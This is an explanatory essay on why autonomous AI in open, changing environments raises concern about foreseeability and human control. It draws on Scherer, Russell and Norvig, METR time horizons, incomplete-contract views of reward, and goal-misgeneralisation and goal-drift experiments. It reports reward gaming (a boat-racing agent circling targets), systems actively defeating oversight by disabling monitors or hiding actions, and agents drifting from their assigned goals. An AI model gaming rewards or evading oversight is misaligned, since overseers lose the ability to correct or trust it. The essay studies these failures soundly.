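# Why autonomous action in changing environments is a distinctive source of concern about AI

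## What autonomy and a changing environment mean, and what is claimed about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for machines that do things that would require intelligence if a person did them. Some of these machines also act autonomously, which means that a person sets the task and the machine works out the steps and carries them out. Much of the worry about AI starts from this ability. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the attorney Scherer (2016) called the ability to act autonomously "the most obvious feature of AI that separates it from earlier technologies". His examples were driving a car and building an investment portfolio, which computers could already do without a person in control or even watching. He argued that, because of this ability, designers may not foresee what such a system will do and people may not be able to keep control of it.

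The usual worry is about machines that act autonomously in complex, changing surroundings, where they run into situations nobody prepared them for. Hardly anyone is alarmed by a chess program, even though it picks its own moves. Whether the combination sets AI apart depends a good deal on how one defines autonomy and a changing environment, and writers on AI disagree on the definitions.

### Agents, automation and autonomy

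An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), the leading textbook of the field, defines an agent more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Scherer pointed out that if a goal is simply an end that somebody can state precisely, then even a stamping machine arguably has one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. All involve acting on an environment, but only some require long-range planning. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, states that there is no consensus on what defines an agent (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*).

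Automation means that a machine carries out a procedure people fixed in advance. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction at each step. Neither word implies free will or consciousness. Beyond this basic meaning, people who write about autonomous machines use "autonomy" in at least three different senses.

Lawyers tend to call a machine autonomous when nobody is giving it orders. Scherer adopted the legal scholar David Vladeck's definition, under which an autonomous machine acts without direct human instruction and on information that it gathers and analyses itself. Elsewhere Scherer left out the information and referred only to operating free from human direction, monitoring and control. The shorter version covers a lot of ordinary machinery. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*,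 observed that many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, and so count as highly autonomous under a definition of this sort, although they affect only the product on the line.

Russell and Norvig define autonomy by where an agent's behaviour comes from, regardless of whether a supervisor is present. On their account, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns for itself. They treat this kind of autonomy as a goal, since learning can make up for whatever the designer got wrong or left out. It goes together with adaptiveness, a system's ability to change its behaviour in response to what it encounters after release. Raji and Bashir reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents and found that many of the authors rely on this textbook account.

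Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for their part, ask how much supervision remains. They adapted a six-level scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers drew up for cars:

- At A.0 a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it acts for) dictates.
- At A.1 it automates a single task, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
- At A.2 it handles a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over at any time.
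- At A.3 it does most things alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions.
- At A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
- At A.5 it needs no oversight at all.

Each step up this scale saves human effort by reducing outside direction, which also creates the risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not think A.5 is a desirable goal, except perhaps for a system with limited capabilities, reliable aims and no way to affect anything outside its enclosure.

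A system can be autonomous in one of these senses but not the other. A thermostat can run for ten years without anybody touching it, yet everything it does follows from a rule that its maker chose, so it has plenty of autonomy on the short legal definition and none on Russell and Norvig's. A robot that learns on the job under a trainer's constant supervision is autonomous on Russell and Norvig's definition but not on the legal one. The distinction helps separate Scherer's two difficulties, foresight and control. Problems with foresight come mostly from behaviour that no designer specified, and they remain even under close supervision. Control is difficult mostly when the supervisor is absent or slow, which can happen even with a machine whose every rule is known.

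Several writers treat autonomy as part of a broader notion. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into four parts: how complex a system's goals are, how complex the environments are in which it can reach them, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can work without human intervention. A program that plays any board game expertly scores higher on environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep autonomy separate and list three other dimensions: efficacy (what a system can perceive and change), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can do). On OpenAI's account, a system that can cope only with simple surroundings is less agentic for that reason, so one cannot ask what autonomy contributes by itself, as Scherer's critics might want to.

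### What makes surroundings complex and changing

Russell and Norvig classify environments by several properties. An environment is partly observable if the agent's sensors miss something relevant. It is uncertain if the present state and the agent's action do not fully determine what happens next, and dynamic if it can change while the agent is deciding. It may also contain other agents. A crossword has none of these properties because the solver sees the whole grid and nothing in it changes on its own. Poker has hidden cards, chance and opponents, but the game does not change while a player thinks. Driving belongs to the hardest class. According to Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of their textbook, driving has all four properties. It is also continuous, each decision affects later ones, and the agent does not fully know how its environment works.

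Another property, openness, matters more to the worry about AI than any single item on that list. An environment is open if nobody can list its possible situations in advance and it may change while the system operates. City streets and the internet are examples. A game with fixed rules is closed, however hard it is to play well. Backgammon involves dice and an opponent, but its rules determine every position that can arise.

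Change in an open environment has three sources, which differ in how well past records help designers anticipate them. The first is outside events, such as a snowfall or a redesigned website. These may surprise the system, but they would have happened without it, so records of old snowfalls are still some guide to new ones. The second is other agents, who can adapt to the system. Drivers who learn that a driverless car always yields can start cutting in front of it, and then records of how people drove before the car arrived no longer describe how they drive around it. The third is the system's own actions. Chan and colleagues cite research on prediction algorithms which, depending on how their developers train them, can end up shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. The system then has to deal with conditions it helped create, which nobody could have recorded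 before it was switched on.

### Five machines on two scales

Rating some familiar machines on both scales shows where the concern lies. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned the autonomy levels for AlphaGo (DeepMind's program for the board game Go), Waymo's driverless car and the software agent. The software agent is Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools that let it operate a computer.

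| Machine | Autonomy | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping press | None: it repeats one motion | Closed: the same part in the same place |
| Thermostat | Almost none: one rule, one sensor | Changing, but only in temperature |
| AlphaGo | Intermediate (A.3) | Closed: a board and fixed rules |
| Driverless car | High (A.4) | Open: roads, weather, other people |
| Software agent with tools | Intermediate (A.3) | Open: websites, files, other people's services |

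Neither autonomy nor a changing environment seems to cause much concern by itself. AlphaGo chooses moves that its makers could not have chosen, but the worst that can result is a lost game. A thermostat works in surroundings that never stop changing, but its makers specified its response to every change. Self-driving cars and software agents combine autonomy with a changing environment. They choose their own actions in surroundings that nobody has fully described, so they can respond to an unforeseen situation in an unforeseen way when no one is there to intervene.

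The other machines can still be dangerous. A stamping press can crush a hand, but it doesn't raise the particular problem Scherer pointed to, because an engineer can work out beforehand everything it will do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, which runs from E.0 to E.5, covers the kind of danger the press poses. It combines how much a system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. A machine with narrow powers in the physical world gets E.3, which is also their score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. An efficacy score therefore reveals little about how open a system's surroundings are, and capturing the worry about autonomous AI requires tracking both possible impact and openness.

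A machine's place in the table can also change. A.4 describes full independence "in certain circumstances", which makers of driverless cars specify in an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is meant to work. This limits what the car has to handle, as long as it stays within those conditions. Software agents' environments tend to widen instead. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that giving a model new tools can greatly change its profile, so a modest chat program may become an agent on the open internet without any change to the underlying model.

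### Loss of control

People have lost control of a system when they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. Scherer called the loss local when the people legally responsible for operating and supervising the system cannot control it, and general when nobody can. For example, the loss is local if a bank's staff cannot halt their own trading program but the exchange can cut it off. General loss is much worse, though Scherer added that even this need not endanger the public if the system's objectives matched the public's. He thought such a match would be hard to arrange because people are so bad at defining their values. The causes he listed are mostly mundane: a corrupted file, damaged input equipment, a security breach, flawed programming, or the speed at which computers react. He also expected it to be harder to regain control of a system that can learn and adapt.

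People can lose control of an AI system passively or actively. In a passive loss, they stop exercising control, either because they hand decisions to systems that work too fast or too obscurely to follow, or because they come to trust the results and no longer check them. In an active loss, the system's own behaviour defeats their attempts to direct or stop it, for example by disabling a monitor or hiding what it has done. Active loss requires a system capable enough to get around the people in charge, whereas passive loss requires little technical capability and may have no identifiable moment when it happens. Autonomy makes both easier. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report by the German news outlet heise, scientists consider autonomous systems particularly risky because people find it harder to step in and limit the damage.

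### How long a task agents can carry out alone

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent should complete successfully half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs unattended, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traced the horizon from 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the latter. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours. The growth rate, a doubling roughly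 every four months, seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in a blog reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

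Most of this evidence comes from the closed end of the scale, since METR built its tasks to be self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a new round of METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving where a computer can check the answer but remained weaker where the work calls for judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Figures from real work are lower as well. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates its own agents' success rate at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March,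 and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do on real research tasks. He is right that the levels are lower, but success on OpenAI's messier tasks also roughly doubled or better in seven months. The gap reduces the worry about open environments in one way and adds to it in another, because an agent that fails at half of its longer tasks is less able to carry out anything elaborate but also makes more mistakes wherever people have put it to work.

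### What "distinctive" could mean

Scherer wrote that autonomy "separates" AI from earlier technologies. This could mean that no earlier machine had any autonomy, that AI has much more of it than earlier machines did, or that each of AI's features is familiar and only their combination is new. Refuting one of these claims does not refute the others.

The claim that AI is new in kind is the boldest, and a single counterexample would refute it. Under the short legal definition there are many, including the thermostat. A defender can instead use Russell and Norvig's sense and argue that machines which take their behaviour from experience are new. That position is easier to defend, but it covers less than it seems to. Scherer's own example of surprising behaviour was computer chess, and he followed the statistician Nate Silver in attributing the unexpected moves largely to brute calculation,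 so the narrower claim would exclude a program like that.

If the difference is one of degree, graded scales are the right way to describe it, and most recent writers on agents use them. Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and a system like GPT-4, and Chan and colleagues decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. The rising time horizons fit this reading well. It is also the least alarming reading, since a difference of degree might need only more of the oversight that people already use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend roughly that, with stronger supervision for more independent systems, but it remains an open question whether supervision can keep pace with independence.

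The claim about combination fits the table of machines best. Chan and colleagues similarly name four marks of agency that they say count most together: a system gets a goal without instructions on how to reach it, affects the world with no person in between, behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and plans over a long period. Some scholars reject describing AI as having agency. Chan and colleagues quote Johnson and Verdicchio, who wrote in 2017 that the designers of computational artefacts control how they behave, and discuss others who call AI agency a myth that hides human responsibility. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, AI is not distinctive on any reading of the claim. Chan and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with people, but answer that designers clearly lack full control over systems that learn, and that denying this makes the harm harder to anticipate.

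The combination claim is weaker when AI is compared with people and organizations. Chan and colleagues explain agency partly through principal–agent theory, which economists developed to describe relationships between people. For example, an owner hires a manager, cannot spell out every step, and has to live with the manager's choices. Scherer's sentence compares AI with earlier technologies, and the combination may well be new among those, but employees and companies have always pursued loosely stated goals by means they chose themselves, in surroundings just as open.

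## Why designers cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will do

People who delegate a choice usually give up some knowledge of what the choice will be. A designer who could work out in advance everything a machine ought to do could write it all down and would have nothing left to delegate. The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, was among the first to warn about this. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that reviewed past games and changed how much weight they gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer, using tactics that could be "quite unforeseen".

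Wiener allowed that people might always be able to explain a machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps only long after the machine had finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt from a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have stopped the factory at any time but didn't know it was necessary. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. He advised that anyone who starts a machine too fast to correct should be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

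### Predicting the goal but not the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) uses Deep Blue to explain why designers cannot foresee everything their machines will do. A toaster's designer can picture what the heating element will do to the bread. Deep Blue's programmers could not work this way, because chess has far too many positions to store a move for each. If they had stored the moves they themselves thought best, the machine would have played no better than they did. To beat Kasparov, they had to give up the ability to predict its specific moves, though they could still correctly predict that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

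Scherer added that surprising solutions are often what the designer wants. Besides chess programs, he described C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying cancer. Pathologists suspected that the stroma, the supportive tissue around a tumour, might improve predictions of a patient's prospects based on the tumour cells. C-Path found that in breast cancer the stroma was a better guide than the tumour cells, which contradicted prevailing medical opinion. Scherer explained such results with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people who are short of time settle for a satisfactory answer instead of looking for the best one. A computer can search many more possibilities, including ones that an expert would dismiss. Since this makes AI useful, companies have a commercial reason to build systems that will surprise them.

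Scherer admitted that the surprises had so far stayed within narrow tasks such as chess. He expected this to change as systems became more versatile and kept learning after release, when even a careful designer cannot know what they will experience. Autonomy also matters because an agent that works alone may act on an unexpected conclusion before anybody sees it, whereas doctors could check C-Path's finding before they changed anyone's treatment.

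### Why more rules do not solve the problem

A designer could not feasibly write a rule for every situation an autonomous system might face, because there are too many. Suppose that only 20 features of a delivery robot's surroundings matter, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is raining, whether the gate is open, or whether a child is nearby. If any combination can occur, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations. At one minute per rule, the designer would need about two years, working nonstop. Ten more features would raise the total to more than a billion situations and the time to about two thousand years.

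In practice, a single rule can cover many situations. "Stop if a child is in front of you" applies whatever the weather. Such a rule works as long as no other feature of the situation changes what the robot should do, but exceptions soon make designers consider combinations of features again. For example, a robot on a railway crossing should stop for a child only if no train is due.

Even in a closed environment like chess, there can be too many situations for designers to foresee each one. In an open environment, they also can't list every feature that might matter. If nobody thought of wet cement, a robot's rules won't check for it, and the robot will treat a freshly laid pavement like any other.

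### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Designers tend to give the system an objective and let it find the steps. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the objective is a reward function, which assigns a score to what the system does in each state of its world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing a reward function to writing a contract. Ideally, a contract would specify what each side gets for every action in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars concluded decades ago that people can almost never write such a contract. The parties cannot think of everything, careful drafting costs money, and some of what they care about is impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane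 destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Reward functions have gaps because designers overlook things, decide that further engineering isn't worth the cost, or value something they don't know how to score. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling around a group of targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The boat race took place in a closed environment, where a patient designer could have found the fault in advance. In an open environment, the designer also has to provide for situations that they could not have foreseen.

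Adding measurable goals does not always solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom on jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the designer of a driverless car might have to reward speed less than would otherwise be ideal, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to measure.

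### What an omission can cost

An incomplete objective may still be good enough, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when it is not. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. The machine then maximizes this objective. It reduces the omitted attributes only because they take up resources that could raise its score. If the machine ever settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value, since otherwise the machine could raise its score by cutting that attribute further.

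Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. Let U(s) be the value of a state s to the person, and let C(s) ≤ 0 express the limit on resources. The first condition is that, for any value u, the states that satisfy both C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the machine can drive the person's utility below any level, whichever attributes the objective includes.

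In an example with invented numbers, the owner of a video service cares about revenue and viewers' well-being, which can add up to at most 20 points. For each attribute, the owner values the first 10 points at one unit each and any further points at half a unit each. Each point below zero subtracts one unit. The owner tells the system to maximize revenue and does not mention well-being. The system starts with 4 points of revenue and 16 of well-being, and keeps converting well-being into revenue.

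| Revenue | Well-being | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 |
| 50 | −30 | 0 |
| 120 | −100 | −35 |

The owner gains at first, so anyone judging the system by its early results would approve of it. After the second row, each new point of revenue adds half a unit of value and takes away a whole one. How bad the outcome gets depends on how far well-being can fall. If it cannot drop below 5, the system stops at a value of 17.5, and the owner is slightly better off than at the start despite the omission. If well-being can fall indefinitely, so can the value. The harm also depends on diminishing returns, because if every point counted in full, the total would be 20 in every row and the omission would make no difference to the owner.

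The theorem's harshest assumption is that the machine pursues one fixed objective forever. Real owners look at the results and change their minds. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person revise the objective at regular intervals, the outcome improved a lot. As long as the machine does not waste resources, the person can name the attributes that matter most at the moment, collect the gains, and change the objective or switch the machine off before the losses begin. In the example, the owner would stop at 10 and 10. But this works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, which was not true for Wiener's bottle manufacturer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a machine that leaves all the omitted attributes unchanged. This would prevent the loss too, but such a machine is hard to build because the designer would have to protect many things that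 nobody has listed.

### Objections

Unforeseen actions are not necessarily harmful. Deep Blue's unpredictable moves won the match, and Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, credits AlphaGo's victory over the human champion to its ability to make moves outside the normal human range. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that a system's specific behaviour may be unpredictable even if its programmers do everything right and the system is safe. However, Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for confidence, because the rules of chess define winning and a bad move could do no damage beyond the board. The designer of an agent that works on the open internet has neither advantage, and cannot rule out harm in the usual way, by predicting what the system will do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare such a designer to an engineer who has no idea how his airplane will fly but promises that it is very safe. They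 think the designer would have to define good behaviour by its consequences, as whatever does not harm people, and then verify that the system is really trying to achieve that.

Designers can often foresee the kind of harm even when they cannot foresee the act. Scherer quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's observation that some injury is foreseeable with any new technology, though how and when it happens may not be. Rane argues that the creators of AI systems, unlike their customers, know to expect unexpected behavior. This seems right, and it may matter a great deal when courts decide who should pay. Expecting some harm also justifies general precautions, such as low speeds for a driverless car or a spending limit for a software agent, but it is less useful for choosing specific safeguards. Rane mentions a self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian because it had no concept of jaywalking.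 Everybody involved could have predicted that such a car might hit someone, but preventing this collision required knowing that the car lacked that concept.

Employers also delegate to people whose actions they can't predict, and they usually manage well enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in the way, which her contract doesn't mention, and she walks around it. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract, because she knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Rane adds that people can predict each other because they share a biology, many basic experiences and often a culture. When Anthropic's Claude was put in charge of a vending machine, it stocked the machine with cubes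 of tungsten metal, which an employer probably would not have thought to forbid. Custom doesn't fill every gap among people either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite auto repair shops that rewarded mechanics for each completed repair, which led them to mislead customers about what needed fixing.

The vase example predates the spread of large language models, which have weakened it considerably. These models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a current one would probably know to avoid the vase without being told. But agents may not apply such knowledge reliably when they act. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models in 205 simulated scenarios. The requests looked simple, but the right solution depended on something the user had not mentioned, such as a privacy boundary or the risk of a catastrophe, which the agent could discover by exploring.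 The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter designed the scenarios to contain a hidden catch, so agents should do better on ordinary errands, and newer models may have improved. Still, the result suggests that models do not yet fill gaps in instructions as dependably as a sensible employee. *AURA* (2026) likewise reports that agents often answer the literal question and miss the need behind it. It proposes that the agent estimate how far the two differ before using any tools, and investigate its surroundings accordingly.

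Some requests are too ambiguous for even a perfect reader to know what the user wants. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its wording and context together do not settle which actions the user wants. "Clean up my inbox" might mean archiving old messages or deleting them, and an agent that goes ahead without asking has to guess. Asking lets the user foresee more of what the agent will do, but it also returns some of the work that the user wanted to hand over. Scherer also quotes a warning that an AI system could know exactly what people meant and still be indifferent to it. Whether a system acts on what it understands depends on its training, and trained behaviour can fail in conditions that the training did not cover.

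## How learned behaviour goes wrong when conditions change

Training adjusts a system until it does well, on average, in the situations its designers provide. Its behaviour in other situations is a side effect that nobody chose, and may be good or bad. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training or testing and those it encounters in use, and it is almost certain to occur in open environments.

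### What a low average error guarantees

Let L(x) measure how badly a system does in situation x, and let P(x) be the share of training situations that are of type x. Training tries to keep the expected loss low:

R_P = Σ P(x) L(x)

In use, the same situations may occur in different proportions, Q(x), and the loss that matters to the owner is

R_Q = Σ Q(x) L(x)

A system with a low average error in its training conditions can still have a high average error in new ones, because it may make large errors in situations that were rare in training. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot might fail on 1% of its trips over clear pavement and 20% of its trips over snow. Its overall failure rate would be close to 1% where snow was rare, but would rise towards 20% as snow became more common.

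| Surface | Failure rate | Share of trips in training | Share of trips in a hard winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 95% | 50% |
| Snow | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Average failure rate | | 1.95% | 10.5% |

The robot's average failure rate is more than five times as high as before, but only because snow has become more common. Its failure rate on each kind of trip has not risen.

The rarer a situation is in training, the worse a system can perform in it while still having a low average loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, and a type of situation makes up a share p of training, then a system with an average loss of ε can have a loss as high as ε/p in that type. So a robot with an average failure rate of 1% could fail on every trip over snow if those trips made up 1% of its training. If its training included no snow, the average puts no limit on how often it fails there.

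Systems often cope with new conditions that resemble old ones, so the lack of a guarantee does not mean that failure is likely. But the designer cannot tell from average performance which new conditions the system can handle. A change can also alter which action is right, as when a town bans robots from its pavements. Some systems cause such changes through their own actions.

### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong thing

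A system in unfamiliar conditions may become incompetent, like a robot that gets stuck or wanders about. Or it may stay competent but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

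Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated game levels, always with a coin at the right-hand end. Getting the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned anything. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin had always led to the same reward, so the agents could not learn the difference from the reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

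Unlike the boat-racing system described earlier, which scored highly on a faulty reward function, the CoinRun agents had a correct reward function and scored badly on it once the coin moved. Correcting the reward function is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of failure.

Behaviour like this usually fits more than one goal. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be misleading to say that such a system has a single goal.

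Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to tell the two failures apart. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were not optimising for anything. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation when the intended reward is low but the goal-seeking explanation is more probable. On a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

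In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key it could get. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys was an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing because it helps to achieve another goal, but the agent kept pursuing it when extra keys no longer helped.

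Langosco and colleagues think competent failures might be more dangerous than incompetent ones. Incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Autonomy makes this worse because competent failures are harder to notice. A robot stuck in a snowdrift soon attracts attention, but one that promptly delivers every parcel to last year's addresses looks as if it is working. Competent failures are not always the more dangerous kind, though. A car that stops recognising the road at motorway speed is extremely dangerous without pursuing any goal, and an agent that misses a coin because it is pursuing the wrong goal harms nobody. The harm from a misgeneralised goal depends on what the agent is able to do in pursuit of it.

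### Why coping with change requires a causal model

An agent that performed well under every change would avoid both failures. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that such an agent must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, which specifies what would happen if something were different. Correlations are not enough. A falling barometer is correlated with storms, for example, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm.

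Richens and Everitt define an agent's regret, δ, as the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. They prove, roughly, that if an agent keeps its regret low under a large enough set of shifts, an observer could use its choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. For small δ, the errors in the model grow in proportion to δ. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact.

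An invented example shows how this is possible. A robot can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. The bridge takes 10 minutes, or 30 if it is icy, and the tunnel always takes 15. The bridge is faster on average when the probability of ice is below 25%, since 10 + 20 × 0.25 = 15. Ice never forms in warm weather, and in cold weather it forms with a probability a that the observer does not know. The observer makes the weather cold with probability q, tells the robot what q is, and gradually raises it. The probability of ice is then qa. If the robot always makes the best choice and switches to the tunnel at q = 0.5, then 0.5a = 0.25, so a = 0.5. The observer has learned how often cold causes ice from the robot's choices alone, so those choices must contain that information. If the robot's regret can be as high as one minute, it might switch when the probability of ice is anywhere between 20%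 and 30%, so a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

The proof uses the same idea, with mixtures of changes to many variables, including ones the agent never observes. It makes demanding assumptions:

- The agent copes with every mixture of a broad class of changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.
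- The best choice depends on the state of the environment, and the environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions.
- The agent's decision does not itself affect the environment. This leaves out a trader whose orders move prices, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result to such cases.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that pursue goals over several steps. It also shows that an optimal agent that considers only immediate results does not need to learn how its actions change the environment. Neither result makes robustness in an open environment easy. Richens and Everitt's theorem deals with changes to existing variables, and a new variable, like the wet cement that nobody thought of, does not fit naturally into it.

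The theorem raises a safety concern because Richens and Everitt also proved that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective that depends on the same variables, without more data. The knowledge that lets an agent cope with change would therefore be as useful for pursuing a wrong goal as the right one, and planning depends mostly on knowing what causes what. This does not prove that a robust agent will make long-term plans, since the theorem concerns single decisions and does not cover how the agent uses its knowledge. Richens and Everitt also see an advantage, because engineers could extract the model from a robust agent and learn from it how the system under the agent's control works. Training does not always provide such a model, however. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, so no agent could have learned from the data which of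 the two produced the reward.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

AI agents built on language models work from a growing record of instructions, messages and their own past actions. This record can change an agent's behaviour during a task even if nobody retrains the model. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund to either maximize profits or minimize carbon emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agents towards the other goal without directly telling them to switch. The researchers ran each test 20 times and scored drift from 0 to 1. An agent scored 0.2 if it put 60% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal, when it would have put in 80% without the pressure. When the instructions simply stated the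 goal, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Instructions that stressed the "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model. With those instructions, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

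Not all of this drift is clearly a mistake. A human fund manager who gets a stream of emails from unhappy stakeholders would probably take them into account too, unless told not to.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Every model showed practically no drift over 30 quarters except the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and had the other models take over from it for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure before, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Some other models seemed to identify the right goal but did not pursue it effectively.

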